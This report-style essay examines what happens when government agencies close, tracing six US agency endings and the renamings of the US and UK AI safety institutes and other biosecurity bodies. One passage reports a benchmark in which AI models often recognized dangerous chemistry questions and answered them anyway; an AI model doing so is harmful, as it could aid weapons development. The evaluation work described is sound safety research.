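The share of closed agencies whose work also ends depends on which agencies researchers count. When British executive agencies ended, their functions disappeared in only 2 percent of cases. In Peters and Hogwood's count of endings in the US federal bureaucracy, about 22 percent had no successor. Of the agencies that Texas legislators have abolished after sunset reviews, 44 percent ended outright. These counts use different definitions, and the agencies also do different kinds of work. British executive agencies run services that a government has to keep providing, while Texas reviewers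 look for bodies the state no longer needs.

The answer also depends on how broadly one describes a function. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, closed at the start of 1985. Its function survived in the Department of Transportation if described as overseeing airlines, but ended if described as deciding which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Almost any function survives if described broadly enough, so a fair test has to follow particular duties, employees and sums of money.

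The table does this for six American agencies whose closures had very different results. These cases illustrate the possible outcomes but can't show how common each one is.

| Agency and end date | Legal instrument | Staff | Budget | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board, January 1, 1985 | Acts of 1978 and 1984 | Moved with the surviving duties | Unspent money moved with the surviving duties | Control of domestic routes and fares ended; most of the rest went to the Department of Transportation |
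| Office of Technology Assessment, September 29, 1995 | Congress withdrew its funding | 143 full-time jobs ended, apart from a small closing team | About $22 million a year, withdrawn | Stopped; another agency began similar work in 2002 |
| Interstate Commerce Commission, January 1, 1996 | Act of 1995 | Moved with the surviving duties | Unspent money moved with the surviving duties | Some repealed; rail went to a new board and trucking to the Department of Transportation |
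| Bureau of Mines, March 1996 | Appropriations for fiscal 1996 | 1,000 to 1,200 dismissed; about 600 moved | $155 million in 1995; about two-thirds of programs ended | Safety research and mineral statistics survived; much other research ended |
| National Biological Service, October 1, 1996 | Appropriations process | Almost 1,600 moved | $162 million in 1995; programs moved to the US Geological Survey's budget | Continued |
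| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, April 1, 1999 | Act of 1998 and a reorganization plan | About 250 moved | Absorbed by the State Department, with no savings figure in the plan | Continued in three bureaus |

### Agencies absorbed whole

The National Biological Service had existed for only about three years when it lost its independence and became part of the US Geological Survey. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt had created it by departmental order in 1993 from research units in several bureaus, including the Survey, according to USGS. Fenn (2004), in *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*, describes how the Survey's director waited in the lobby to shake the biologists' hands on their first morning. By 2004, 12 of the 17 directors of the biology division's science centers had backgrounds in the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Park Service, two of the bureaus that had supplied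 the original researchers. Fenn had led the division, so he had a reason to call the merger a success, but his account leaves little doubt that the research continued.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was older and had a firmer legal basis, but it also moved almost intact. An act of October 1998 authorized the State Department to absorb it, and a reorganization plan that December set the date for the move, according to the State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control*. The agency's four bureaus and one from the department were merged into three. Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999) reported that John Holum, the agency's director, stayed on as acting under secretary for arms control.

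### Ending the rules before the agency

Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board in stages, starting with the powers it was best known for. Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, most of the board's control over domestic routes ended in December 1981, and its control over domestic fares ended in January 1983. The board itself was due to close two years later, according to the General Accounting Office, as Congress's watchdog was then called.

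The 1978 act assigned some of the remaining duties to other departments. For example, the Department of Transportation would take over international aviation and the subsidies for flights to small communities. But the act didn't settle what would happen to most of the rules protecting passengers, such as those on overbooked flights, lost baggage and nonsmoking seats. GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) warned six months before the deadline that some of these duties would lapse and that others might remain in law with no agency having the power to enforce them. The board had received more than 8,000 consumer complaints in 1983, so the work was still in demand.

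The Department of Transportation thought no new law was needed because the Federal Trade Commission could protect passengers under its existing powers, but the Civil Aeronautics Board and the commission thought Congress had to act. In October 1984, Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, which gave the department all of the board's authority under the main aviation law that was not ending or moving to another agency. The act also reassigned the board's duties under ten other sets of provisions, including the Animal Welfare Act. Without it, some duties could have ended because nobody had reassigned them, even if Congress wanted them to continue.

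Congress used a similar approach for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railroads and trucking. A Senate report on the bill to close the commission proposed repealing its obsolete duties and dividing the others between a new board and the Secretary of Transportation. According to the Surface Transportation Board's *Legal Resources*, that board took over the economic regulation of freight railroads, and the Department of Transportation took over the licensing and insurance rules for trucking companies. The *ICC Termination Act of 1995* also transferred the staff, property, records and unspent money connected with the work that moved to the board.

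President Clinton signed the act three days before the commission was due to close. In his *Statement on Signing the ICC Termination Act of 1995*, he complained that the act "does not go far enough" in reducing regulation. The new board was at first part of the department, but Congress made it fully independent in 2015. The railroads then had an independent regulator again, though one with fewer powers than the commission.

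### When Congress stops the money

The Bureau of Mines is the best evidence among the six that functions can end with an agency. When it closed, programs worth almost $100 million, or 66 percent of its 1995 total, stopped, according to the Department of the Interior's financial report for that year. The department counted about 1,000 dismissals. Murphy (1997) gives about 1,200 in *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines*, and reports that about 600 employees moved to other agencies. Depending on the count of dismissals, 33 to 38 percent of the staff kept federal jobs, close to the share of the programs that survived.

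The parts of the US Bureau of Mines that closed included six research centers and the division that analyzed regulation and policy. The US Geological Survey took over the mineral statistics, and the Bureau of Land Management took over the helium program until the government could privatize it. Research on mine safety, the reason the Bureau of Mines was founded in 1910, continued in Pittsburgh and Spokane. It moved first to the Energy Department and then to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which received 413 positions in October 1996.

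The Office of Technology Assessment also closed because Congress stopped paying for it, but no other agency took over its work at the time. Republican leaders presented the closure as a way to trim Congress's own budget. Many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought were outside its original charter, Carpenter and Lewis report. The House had voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million in funding, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). In the Senate, an attempt to save the office failed by 54 votes to 45, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close it.

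The Office of Technology Assessment had 143 full-time employees when it closed, according to a notice on its website (1996). The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007) gives a figure of about 200 for the office's final year.

From 2002 Congress directed GAO to build up its own ability to assess new technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). This suggests that the office's closure left a gap, although critics had argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. GAO produced 16 assessments by 2019, or about one a year. The old office had produced about 750 publications in 23 years, or about 33 a year, although many were background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings rather than full assessments.

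In 2019 GAO created a new science and technology office, with plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, about as many staff as Congress had dismissed when it closed the old office 24 years earlier. Congress had never repealed the law that set up the old office, so it could also have revived that office by funding it and reestablishing its oversight board and outside advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out.

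### Does closing an agency save money?

The government saves more when it ends an agency's work than when it only moves that work. The programs that ended with the Bureau of Mines had cost almost $100 million a year. The US Geological Survey's budget request for fiscal 1997 included $2 million for unemployment and workers' compensation payments to the bureau's former employees, according to LTER Network News' *USGS FY 97 Budget Expands Scientific Mission* (1996). That wasn't the full cost of the closure, but it suggests the costs remaining the following year were small compared with the savings. The National Biological Service's programs, by contrast, were added to the Survey's budget.

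Politicians often announce savings before anyone has decided which work will stop. In 1996 Senator Jesse Helms said in a press release that a bill would abolish three foreign policy agencies and save $1.8 billion over four years. The law passed in 1998 led to the closure of only two, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency, and made another agency independent to run international broadcasting. The administration gave no savings figure in its plan, promising only that integration would bring efficiencies over time, according to Government Executive's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999). The official in charge of the merger said total jobs would not fall, though he didn't rule out later reductions as people left.

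The campaign to abolish the Energy Department produced even larger claims. Representative Todd Tiahrt, who sponsored a House bill, said it would save about $20 billion over five years. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, cited an earlier plan's estimate of only $3.5 million. The figures measured different things, since Tiahrt's plan included privatizing or eliminating some of the department's activities, while O'Leary assumed nearly all would continue.

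At a Senate hearing in September 1996, most witnesses and committee members doubted that abolishing the Department of Energy would reduce the deficit, according to AIP's *DOE Opponents Make No Headway in Senate Hearing* (1996). Victor Rezendes of GAO, who unlike Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was not defending his own department, called whether abolition would save taxpayers money a difficult question because some functions would have to continue. He thought other agencies could probably perform them, but "not necessarily better or worse".

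Whoever took over the department's duties would also have taken on its largest costs. Rezendes (1996), in *Department of Energy*, cites the department's estimate that cleaning up its nuclear weapons sites could cost as much as $265 billion. The department also estimated that it could save $200 million to $600 million a year on the cleanup by planning more realistically for how people would later use the land. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times O'Leary's $3.5 million, and closing the department wasn't necessary to achieve those savings.

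Moving work to another agency also creates problems. Officials at the Office of Personnel Management, which had helped close the Interstate Commerce Commission, told GAO that agencies usually accept new functions but often resist taking the employees who perform them. Transferred employees can put existing staff at greater risk of layoffs, and people doing the same job may have different pay grades. Functions with many field offices are especially expensive to move. The closing agency's personnel office also needs outside help to handle dismissals, grievances and appeals.

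Frantz (1997) reviewed earlier case studies in *The high cost of policy termination* and found that closing public programs often has considerable short-term costs. She also detailed a 1981 case in which the federal government ended merchant seamen's right to free health care and closed eight Public Health Service hospitals. Officials had to spend money to limit the harm to communities, patients and staff. Robert Behn, another scholar of termination, had already advised people who want to close an agency to accept higher costs at first.

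Few researchers have measured whether closures save money in the long run, so this is less certain. A proper test would compare total spending on the agency's duties for years before and after the closure, including spending by every agency that inherited them. Counting the old agency's entire budget as savings would overstate the savings whenever its work continued.

### Does it matter who does the work?

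Closing an agency can change policy even when its functions move elsewhere and the law behind them stays the same. Lewis argues that structure determines who can influence a policy. An agency's location, its closeness to the White House and its number of political appointees all affect how it uses its powers.

Rezendes told the Senate that an agency devoted to nuclear cleanup wouldn't have to divide its money among competing programs, as the Energy Department did. But if the agency that produced the waste no longer had to clean it up, it would have less incentive to limit how much it produced.

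President Kennedy kept the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency outside the State Department because he thought its diplomats cared more about relations with individual countries than about alternatives to the arms race, according to the Arms Control Association's commentary *Not with a bang but a whimper* (1999). The commentary credits the agency with pursuing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s despite the State Department's frequent reservations. It predicts that after the agency's merger into the department, career diplomats would take the arms control posts and technical expertise might be lost.

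The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, published the commentary around the time of the merger, so the commentary expresses fears about the merger rather than evidence of its results. It also shows that independence didn't guarantee the agency influence. Under President Reagan, the agency's directors opposed arms control as often as they supported it. Under President Clinton, senior posts stayed empty and officials excluded the agency from important meetings, yet it led the successful effort to extend the treaty indefinitely. The people in charge and the president's interest in the subject seem to have mattered at least as much as the agency's place in government.

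The biologists' work also changed after they joined the US Geological Survey. They had mostly studied small, site-specific problems, but Fenn reports that the Survey helped them take a more strategic view of whole landscapes. He considered this an improvement because urgent local problems can crowd out broader research, though a park manager with a problem at one site might have disagreed.

These cases support Lewis's reply but don't show how large the effect usually is. Lewis did not test it, and politicians who move a function often want a different policy, so some of the change might have happened without the move. In Britain, new executive agencies were no better on average at meeting their targets than the ones they replaced, but Lewis is concerned with who chooses the policy.

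The department that takes over a closed agency's work can also affect whether that work survives later cuts. The Bureau of Mines' former safety research was part of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025, when the department dismissed large numbers of staff. Although President Trump was trying to expand mining, those dismissed included about 170 people who worked on mine safety research and health screening, according to E&E News' *Trump wants mining. Federal mine safety workers are on the chopping block*.

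## What became of the US and UK AI safety institutes?

Neither institute has closed. The American one has had three names since 2023 and the British one has had two. After a different party took power in each country, the new government changed the institute's name and mission but kept its work on whether AI models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

### The American institute

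On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department a long list of tasks. Two days later the department announced a US AI Safety Institute to carry out some of them. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. The institute's planned work included standards for testing AI models and for identifying AI-generated content.

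The Commerce Department, not Congress, created the US AI Safety Institute, and Biden's executive order on AI did not mention it. A later commerce secretary could therefore rename or close it without asking Congress. The institute's work had a firmer legal basis than the institute itself, because a law that took effect at the start of 2021 tells NIST to support AI standards and measurement. NIST would still have that duty if the institute closed.

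The National (2026) reports that NIST launched a consortium of about 200 industry partners in 2024 to support the institute's work. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company, in tests that covered biological skills.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump did so on his first day in office. The repeal removed the institute's instructions but did not abolish it. A later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

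The institute's prospects looked poor for several months. Its first director left in February 2025, and the administration did not send it to that month's AI summit in Paris. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, under a draft announcement, the renamed institute would keep largely the same responsibilities. But on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

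Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he said, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But the institute never had the power to limit anyone, since companies followed its guidance and shared their models voluntarily.

The center's duties changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. It would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for national security risks. CDO Magazine reported that it would also keep developing best practices and serving as a link between government and industry. Its new duties, mostly about competition with other countries, included assessing foreign models for back doors and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. Its duties no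 longer included standards for identifying AI-generated content.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and had a reason to stress what survived. But the administration's own AI Action Plan supports his view. In the plan, published that July, six months after the new administration repealed the order behind the institute, it directed the center to work with other agencies to build tests for national security risks, including biological ones.

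### A third name

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" on their websites and in reports and other non-statutory documents. The order defines the new term as whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It changes the government's terms but not the range of technologies that federal law covers, according to the law firm Wiley (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

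The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that name. NIST seems to have chosen the name to comply with the order's general instruction. By October 2, it had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use the new term. It had last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, on September 30. NIST doesn't say when it renamed the center, but it probably did so within a month of the order. On October 28, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called the center "recently renamed".

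This second renaming did not change the mission. NIST lists the same six duties that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The same page still uses the old initials in the title of an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Other agencies also mix the two terms. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names.

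### Staff, money and testing

The center still exists on paper, but it is unclear whether it can still do its job. The evidence on staff is the weakest, since neither Lutnick's announcement nor NIST's page for the center gives a head count. The leadership has been unstable. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start.

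Congress provided the center with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same ceiling it had set for the institute in fiscal 2024 under Biden, so the renaming brought no visible cut. But the sum is small. The Office of Technology Assessment had more than twice that budget when Congress closed it in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

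Chemistry testing of AI models has continued under all three names. In February 2025, while still called the AI Safety Institute, the body announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. In October 2026 the partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions written by experts. They are realistic questions, such as how to synthesize a particular substance, whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. One aim is to measure how much a model helps a novice. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry.

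Scale ran about 30 leading models on DualChem. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. The models often recognized that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that governments need more of it, but a new benchmark is still good evidence that the center is working.

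There is less evidence about biology. Biosecurity is still one of the center's duties, but the center doesn't have to publish the results of its tests on unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much biological testing it does.

The center could also lose work to other parts of the government. It leads only unclassified evaluations. An executive order from June 2026 includes classified benchmarking of AI models among its measures, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under the Director of National Intelligence. Neither step takes a duty away from the center. But if the most sensitive tests move to classified programs, the center could become less important while keeping its name and budget.

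### The bill to put the center into law

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the center in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2032.

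Members of both parties agreed that the center should exist but had not yet agreed on its size. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the funding figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure too but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

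The bill, which would require a different name for the center, had apparently not become law when NIST adopted the name CAISSI. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. Obernolte has also included the center in a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would override many state AI laws, so the debate over the center's statute could become much more divisive.

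The center's name may also change again. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in December that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" as a general term for artificial intelligence, Giella reports. If he is right, a new statute would probably bring back "AI", giving the center its fourth name in under four years.

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center by order. Its authorization of funding would expire after 2032, but Congress could keep funding the center, as it does many other federal programs whose authorizations have expired. A statute would do less to protect the center's staff. USAID was established by statute, and most of its employees still lost their jobs in 2025.

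### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was not created by an act of Parliament.

Labour won the election of July 2024, and on February 14, 2025, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal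 misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

When the government renamed the institute, it narrowed the mission but kept biology as one of the subjects. Three months later the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It also continued some of its research on AI's effects on society by studying how chatbots persuade people.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team published two studies on the same day. The first, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, concerns specialized models that predict protein structures or design new molecules. Some developers withhold details of these tools to limit misuse. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. If they can, withholding the details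 gives less protection.

The second study, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), examined a safeguard for publicly downloadable protein models, in which developers remove data on dangerous subjects before training. The team found that filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact. But a user who trains the model further may be able to restore what the developers left out.

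The team shares its results with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The institute has advertised annual funding of about £66 million, several times what Congress gives the American center. It is further from de facto termination than the American center, judging by staff, money and published work.

Britain's new governing party thus renamed the institute instead of closing it. British ministers have often closed their predecessors' agencies to distinguish themselves, but renaming this one let a new minister set his own priorities without losing researchers who would have been hard to replace. Existing British closure rates don't apply directly to the institute, though, because they cover executive agencies and arm's-length bodies, and the institute is an ordinary part of its department.

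### Did either institute end?

| Rule | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Alive, under a new name | Alive, under a new name |
| Lewis | Not terminated: new name and some new duties, same location | Not terminated, for the same reason |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Testing continues; the name changes don't count | Testing continues; the work on bias counts as a death only if it was a separate program |
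| Kuipers and colleagues | Two transitions, no termination | One transition, no termination |

Kaufman's rule gives the clearest answer. By that rule both institutes survived, because in each country a continuing group of people stayed in the same parent organization. Lewis also considers whether an agency changed location, and the American center has stayed within NIST while changing its name twice and some of its functions.

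The center's location therefore affects whether it would count as terminated. If a future administration moved it to the Energy Department, renamed it and limited it to classified work, Lewis would have grounds to count a termination, even if every employee moved too. His rule doesn't specify whether changes spread over several years should count together, so a researcher would have to decide whether the changes since 2025 were part of the same event.

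Most of the AI Safety Institute's practical work carried on after the government abandoned "safety" as the institute's stated goal in 2025. That change of purpose is the only basis for saying the institute "died" that year, so calling it a death would be misleading. A researcher interested in political control would still have good reason to record the change.

### The center's risk by Lewis's estimates

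From January 2025 the American center had three of the features that went with early closure in Lewis's data. It had no founding statute, the president belonged to a different party from the one in office when it began, and one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Adding the three coefficients gives the combined effect:

$$e^{0.73+0.52+0.67}=e^{1.92}\approx 6.8$$

The center would therefore face about 6.8 times the hazard rate of termination of an otherwise similar agency with a founding statute, a friendly president and a divided government. The House majority doesn't change this figure, because Republicans controlled the House both when the institute began in 2023 and in 2025–26.

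A multiplier alone doesn't give the chance of closure. Lewis's average rate of 3.8 percent a year already mixes agencies in good and bad positions. Suppose that half of his agency-years belong to statutory agencies, 46 percent fall under a president of the other party and 30 percent under unified government, and that these conditions are independent. The agency in the best position would then have a risk of about 1.5 percent a year, and the center a risk of about 10 percent. At that rate its chance of lasting two years would be

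$$(1-0.10)^2\approx 0.81$$

Even if the model were exactly right, a body in the center's position would survive Trump's first two years about four times out of five, and an agency in the best position would survive them about 97 percent of the time. The center's survival is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, so it is almost no evidence about which risk is correct. Testing the model would require many such bodies. If 20 of them each faced a 10 percent yearly risk, the chance that all 20 would last two years would be about 1.5 percent.

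There are also good reasons not to treat 10 percent as a forecast. Lewis's sample ends in 1997, and a center with a $10 million budget, two levels below a cabinet secretary, might have been too small to be included. Each coefficient has a margin of error, and multiplying the effects compounds the errors. The multiplier also depends on which conditions are included, and adding Lewis's coefficient of 0.38 for Republican presidents would raise it from 6.8 to about 10.

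The model also uses party as a proxy for hostility, which works badly here. Trump attacked Biden's AI policy, but his administration found uses for the center, such as assessing Chinese models, and a Republican wrote the bill to make it permanent. Many agencies in Lewis's data whose founders' party lost power had real enemies in the new government, whereas the center's critics seem to have wanted it to do something different.

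The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections changes two of the inputs, starting in January 2027. Unified government ends, which lowers the sum by 0.67. The House majority will also differ from the one in 2023, which raises it by 0.26.

| Condition | 2025–26 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No founding statute | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| President of a different party from the one at creation | 0.52 | 0.52 |
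| One party controls the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 0 |
| House majority of a different party from the one at creation | 0 | 0.26 |
| Sum | 1.92 | 1.51 |
| Hazard rate multiplied by | 6.8 | 4.5 |

By this calculation the center's risk falls by about a third, from roughly 10 percent a year to between 6 and 7 percent. The increase for the House majority makes little sense in this case. Lewis's method treats a Democratic House as a threat because Republicans held the House when the institute opened, even though a Democratic administration founded it. The House coefficient was also not statistically significant, and without it the multiplier falls to 3.5.

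Divided government makes it more likely that someone in Congress will defend the center, but as long as it has no statute, the commerce secretary can still close it by order. Its risk of closure may also rise with age. The riskiest ages in Lewis's data begin at about five years, which the center will reach in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

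## How secure are the other US bodies that deal with biological risk?

Four other federal bodies whose work involves AI or biological weapons have fared worse than the AI testing center at NIST. Since January 2025 the government has abolished one, broken up another and emptied a third. The fourth, an advisory board assigned to study AI models in biology, has listed no meeting since November 2024.

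### The Homeland Security board on AI

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in late April 2024, according to Gregory's *DHS establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board*. No act of Congress required the board to exist. It advised on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, so biology was at most a small part of its work.

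The new administration ended the AI board in two steps. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator complained that dismissing them without replacements would delay work required by law. In February, President Trump ordered his advisers to identify unnecessary advisory committees. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then ended the board and seven other bodies, effective March 7. The board had lasted about ten months, and DHS named no successor.

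### The White House pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law in December 2022, according to the U.S. Code. The White House opened the office in July 2023, replacing its COVID-19 and mpox teams, AABB (2023) reported. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*.

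President Biden's staff left the office in the first half of 2025. A former White House insider told CNN, in a report that KVIA carried, that it existed "in name only". Trump appointed Gerald Parker to lead the office, but he resigned, and from the middle of the year nobody worked there.

Trump had disbanded a similar White House unit in 2018. This time a statute, the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, made the office harder to abolish but didn't keep it staffed. The statute, still in force in May 2026, makes the office's director the president's principal adviser on pandemics, but that post had been empty for most of a year.

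In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the White House put Sara Brenner, on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services, in charge of the office. She was its only health official. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed her as director in August. The White House told NOTUS that the National Security Council and two other councils were sharing pandemic preparedness work. The office's playbook for responding to outbreaks had also gone to the National Security Council, though former officials didn't know whether anyone there was following it.

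### The office for countering weapons of mass destruction

DHS formed its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in December 2017 and put the head of its nuclear detection office in charge (Crews 2017, *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*). A year later, Congress wrote the office into law, placed an assistant secretary at its head, and set it to expire in 2023. The office worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2024 it reported on how AI might help someone make such weapons.

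The office had problems well before 2025. During Trump's first term, the Los Angeles Times interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and contractors and reported that DHS had quietly cut or dismantled several counterterrorism programs. HSToday reported that leaders of the congressional homeland security committees then asked whether the office was struggling with its mission. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul* described low morale and doubts about key programs since the office opened.

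A bill to renew the WMD office at DHS stalled in the Senate, but the office stayed open past its 2023 deadline. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors when the Department of Government Efficiency was preparing to close it, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. In February 2026 a House member proposed extending the office to February 2027, according to Congress.wiki.

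Congress broke up the office instead. DHS spending laws have long barred the department from using its general reorganization powers without Congress's explicit permission. The administration asked for an exception so it could dismantle this office, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) reports that "Congress agreed". By contrast, officials emptied USAID without Congress's permission.

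The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists where each function and its money went. The money totals about $375 million.

| New home | Main functions | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Training, help for cities, biological support | 216.7 |
| Office of the DHS Secretary | Risk assessment, detection planning, disease surveillance | 57.2 |
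| Science and Technology Directorate | Research on detection and forensics | 54.4 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation scanners | 42.1 |
| Coast Guard, Secret Service and airport security | Portable detectors | 4.6 |

At least $108 million of this is for biology, counting only the biological support program and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center. The risk assessment work, which is closest to the 2024 report on AI, moved to the department's policy office. It shares $33 million with the planning of detection systems.

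The programs kept substantial funding but lost a senior official to argue for them, because a civil servant now coordinates the work instead of an assistant secretary. The Senate Appropriations Committee gave DHS 90 days to explain how it would ensure "no degradation" of the office's functions. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as giving the radiation scanners to the border agency, but expects the work to have much less influence within the department.

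Coyle reported that the office no longer existed by May 2026, although Congress still had to rewrite the section of law that describes it. At the end of August, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) still kept an account in the office's name for money from an earlier spending law. The office therefore remained in two official records months after its staff had dispersed.

### The biosecurity advisory board

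The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity is much older than the other three bodies. The government announced it in March 2004 to oversee "dual-use" research, whose results could save lives or help someone build a weapon. Miller reported in *New US board for biosecurity* that the board was to rely on voluntary guidelines. Congress gave the board some duties in 2006, and in December 2022 added a section to the U.S. Code that requires it to exist.

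The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) costs little to run. The National Institutes of Health's page on the board lists an annual cost of $147,127, plus a fifth of one employee's time. In September 2026 the page listed five voting members, although the board can have 25.

Its current task is to find ways to limit the risk from computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Officials asked it to consider how to test whether AI models can help with this, and how to control who uses them. But the officials based the task on a 2024 policy for dual-use research, which a new policy replaced in July 2026, according to the CITI Program.

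The board may still be active, although NIH had listed no meetings for 22 months as of September 2026, the last being in November 2024. The board has met again after two longer gaps in the list, one of 32 months between May 2017 and January 2020 and another of 25 months immediately afterward. Its charter expects about three meetings a year, but NIH lists only 28 since June 2005.

The charter is a bigger problem because it dates from April 7, 2024, and expires after two years unless the government renews it. Renewal used to be routine, as in NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018). In September 2026 the board's page still showed the 2024 charter. Either the page was out of date, or the charter had lapsed while the law requiring the board remained in force.

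| Body | Legal basis | Opened | Size | Action since 2025 | Who has its duties | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Board | Department's decision | 2024 | Advisory board | Members dismissed, then closed by notice | No named successor | Abolished |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Statute, 2022 | 2023 | 15 staff at peak | Staff left; no closing order | Three White House councils share them | Exists in law; one health official |
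| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | Departmental decision, then statute | 2017 | About 250 staff; $375 million in programs | Congress approved its breakup | Seven parts of DHS | Gone, but still described in law |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Statutes, 2006 and 2022 | 2004 | Five voting members; $147,127 a year | No closing order | Still its own | Required by law; charter possibly lapsed |

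### Should an empty office count as a death?

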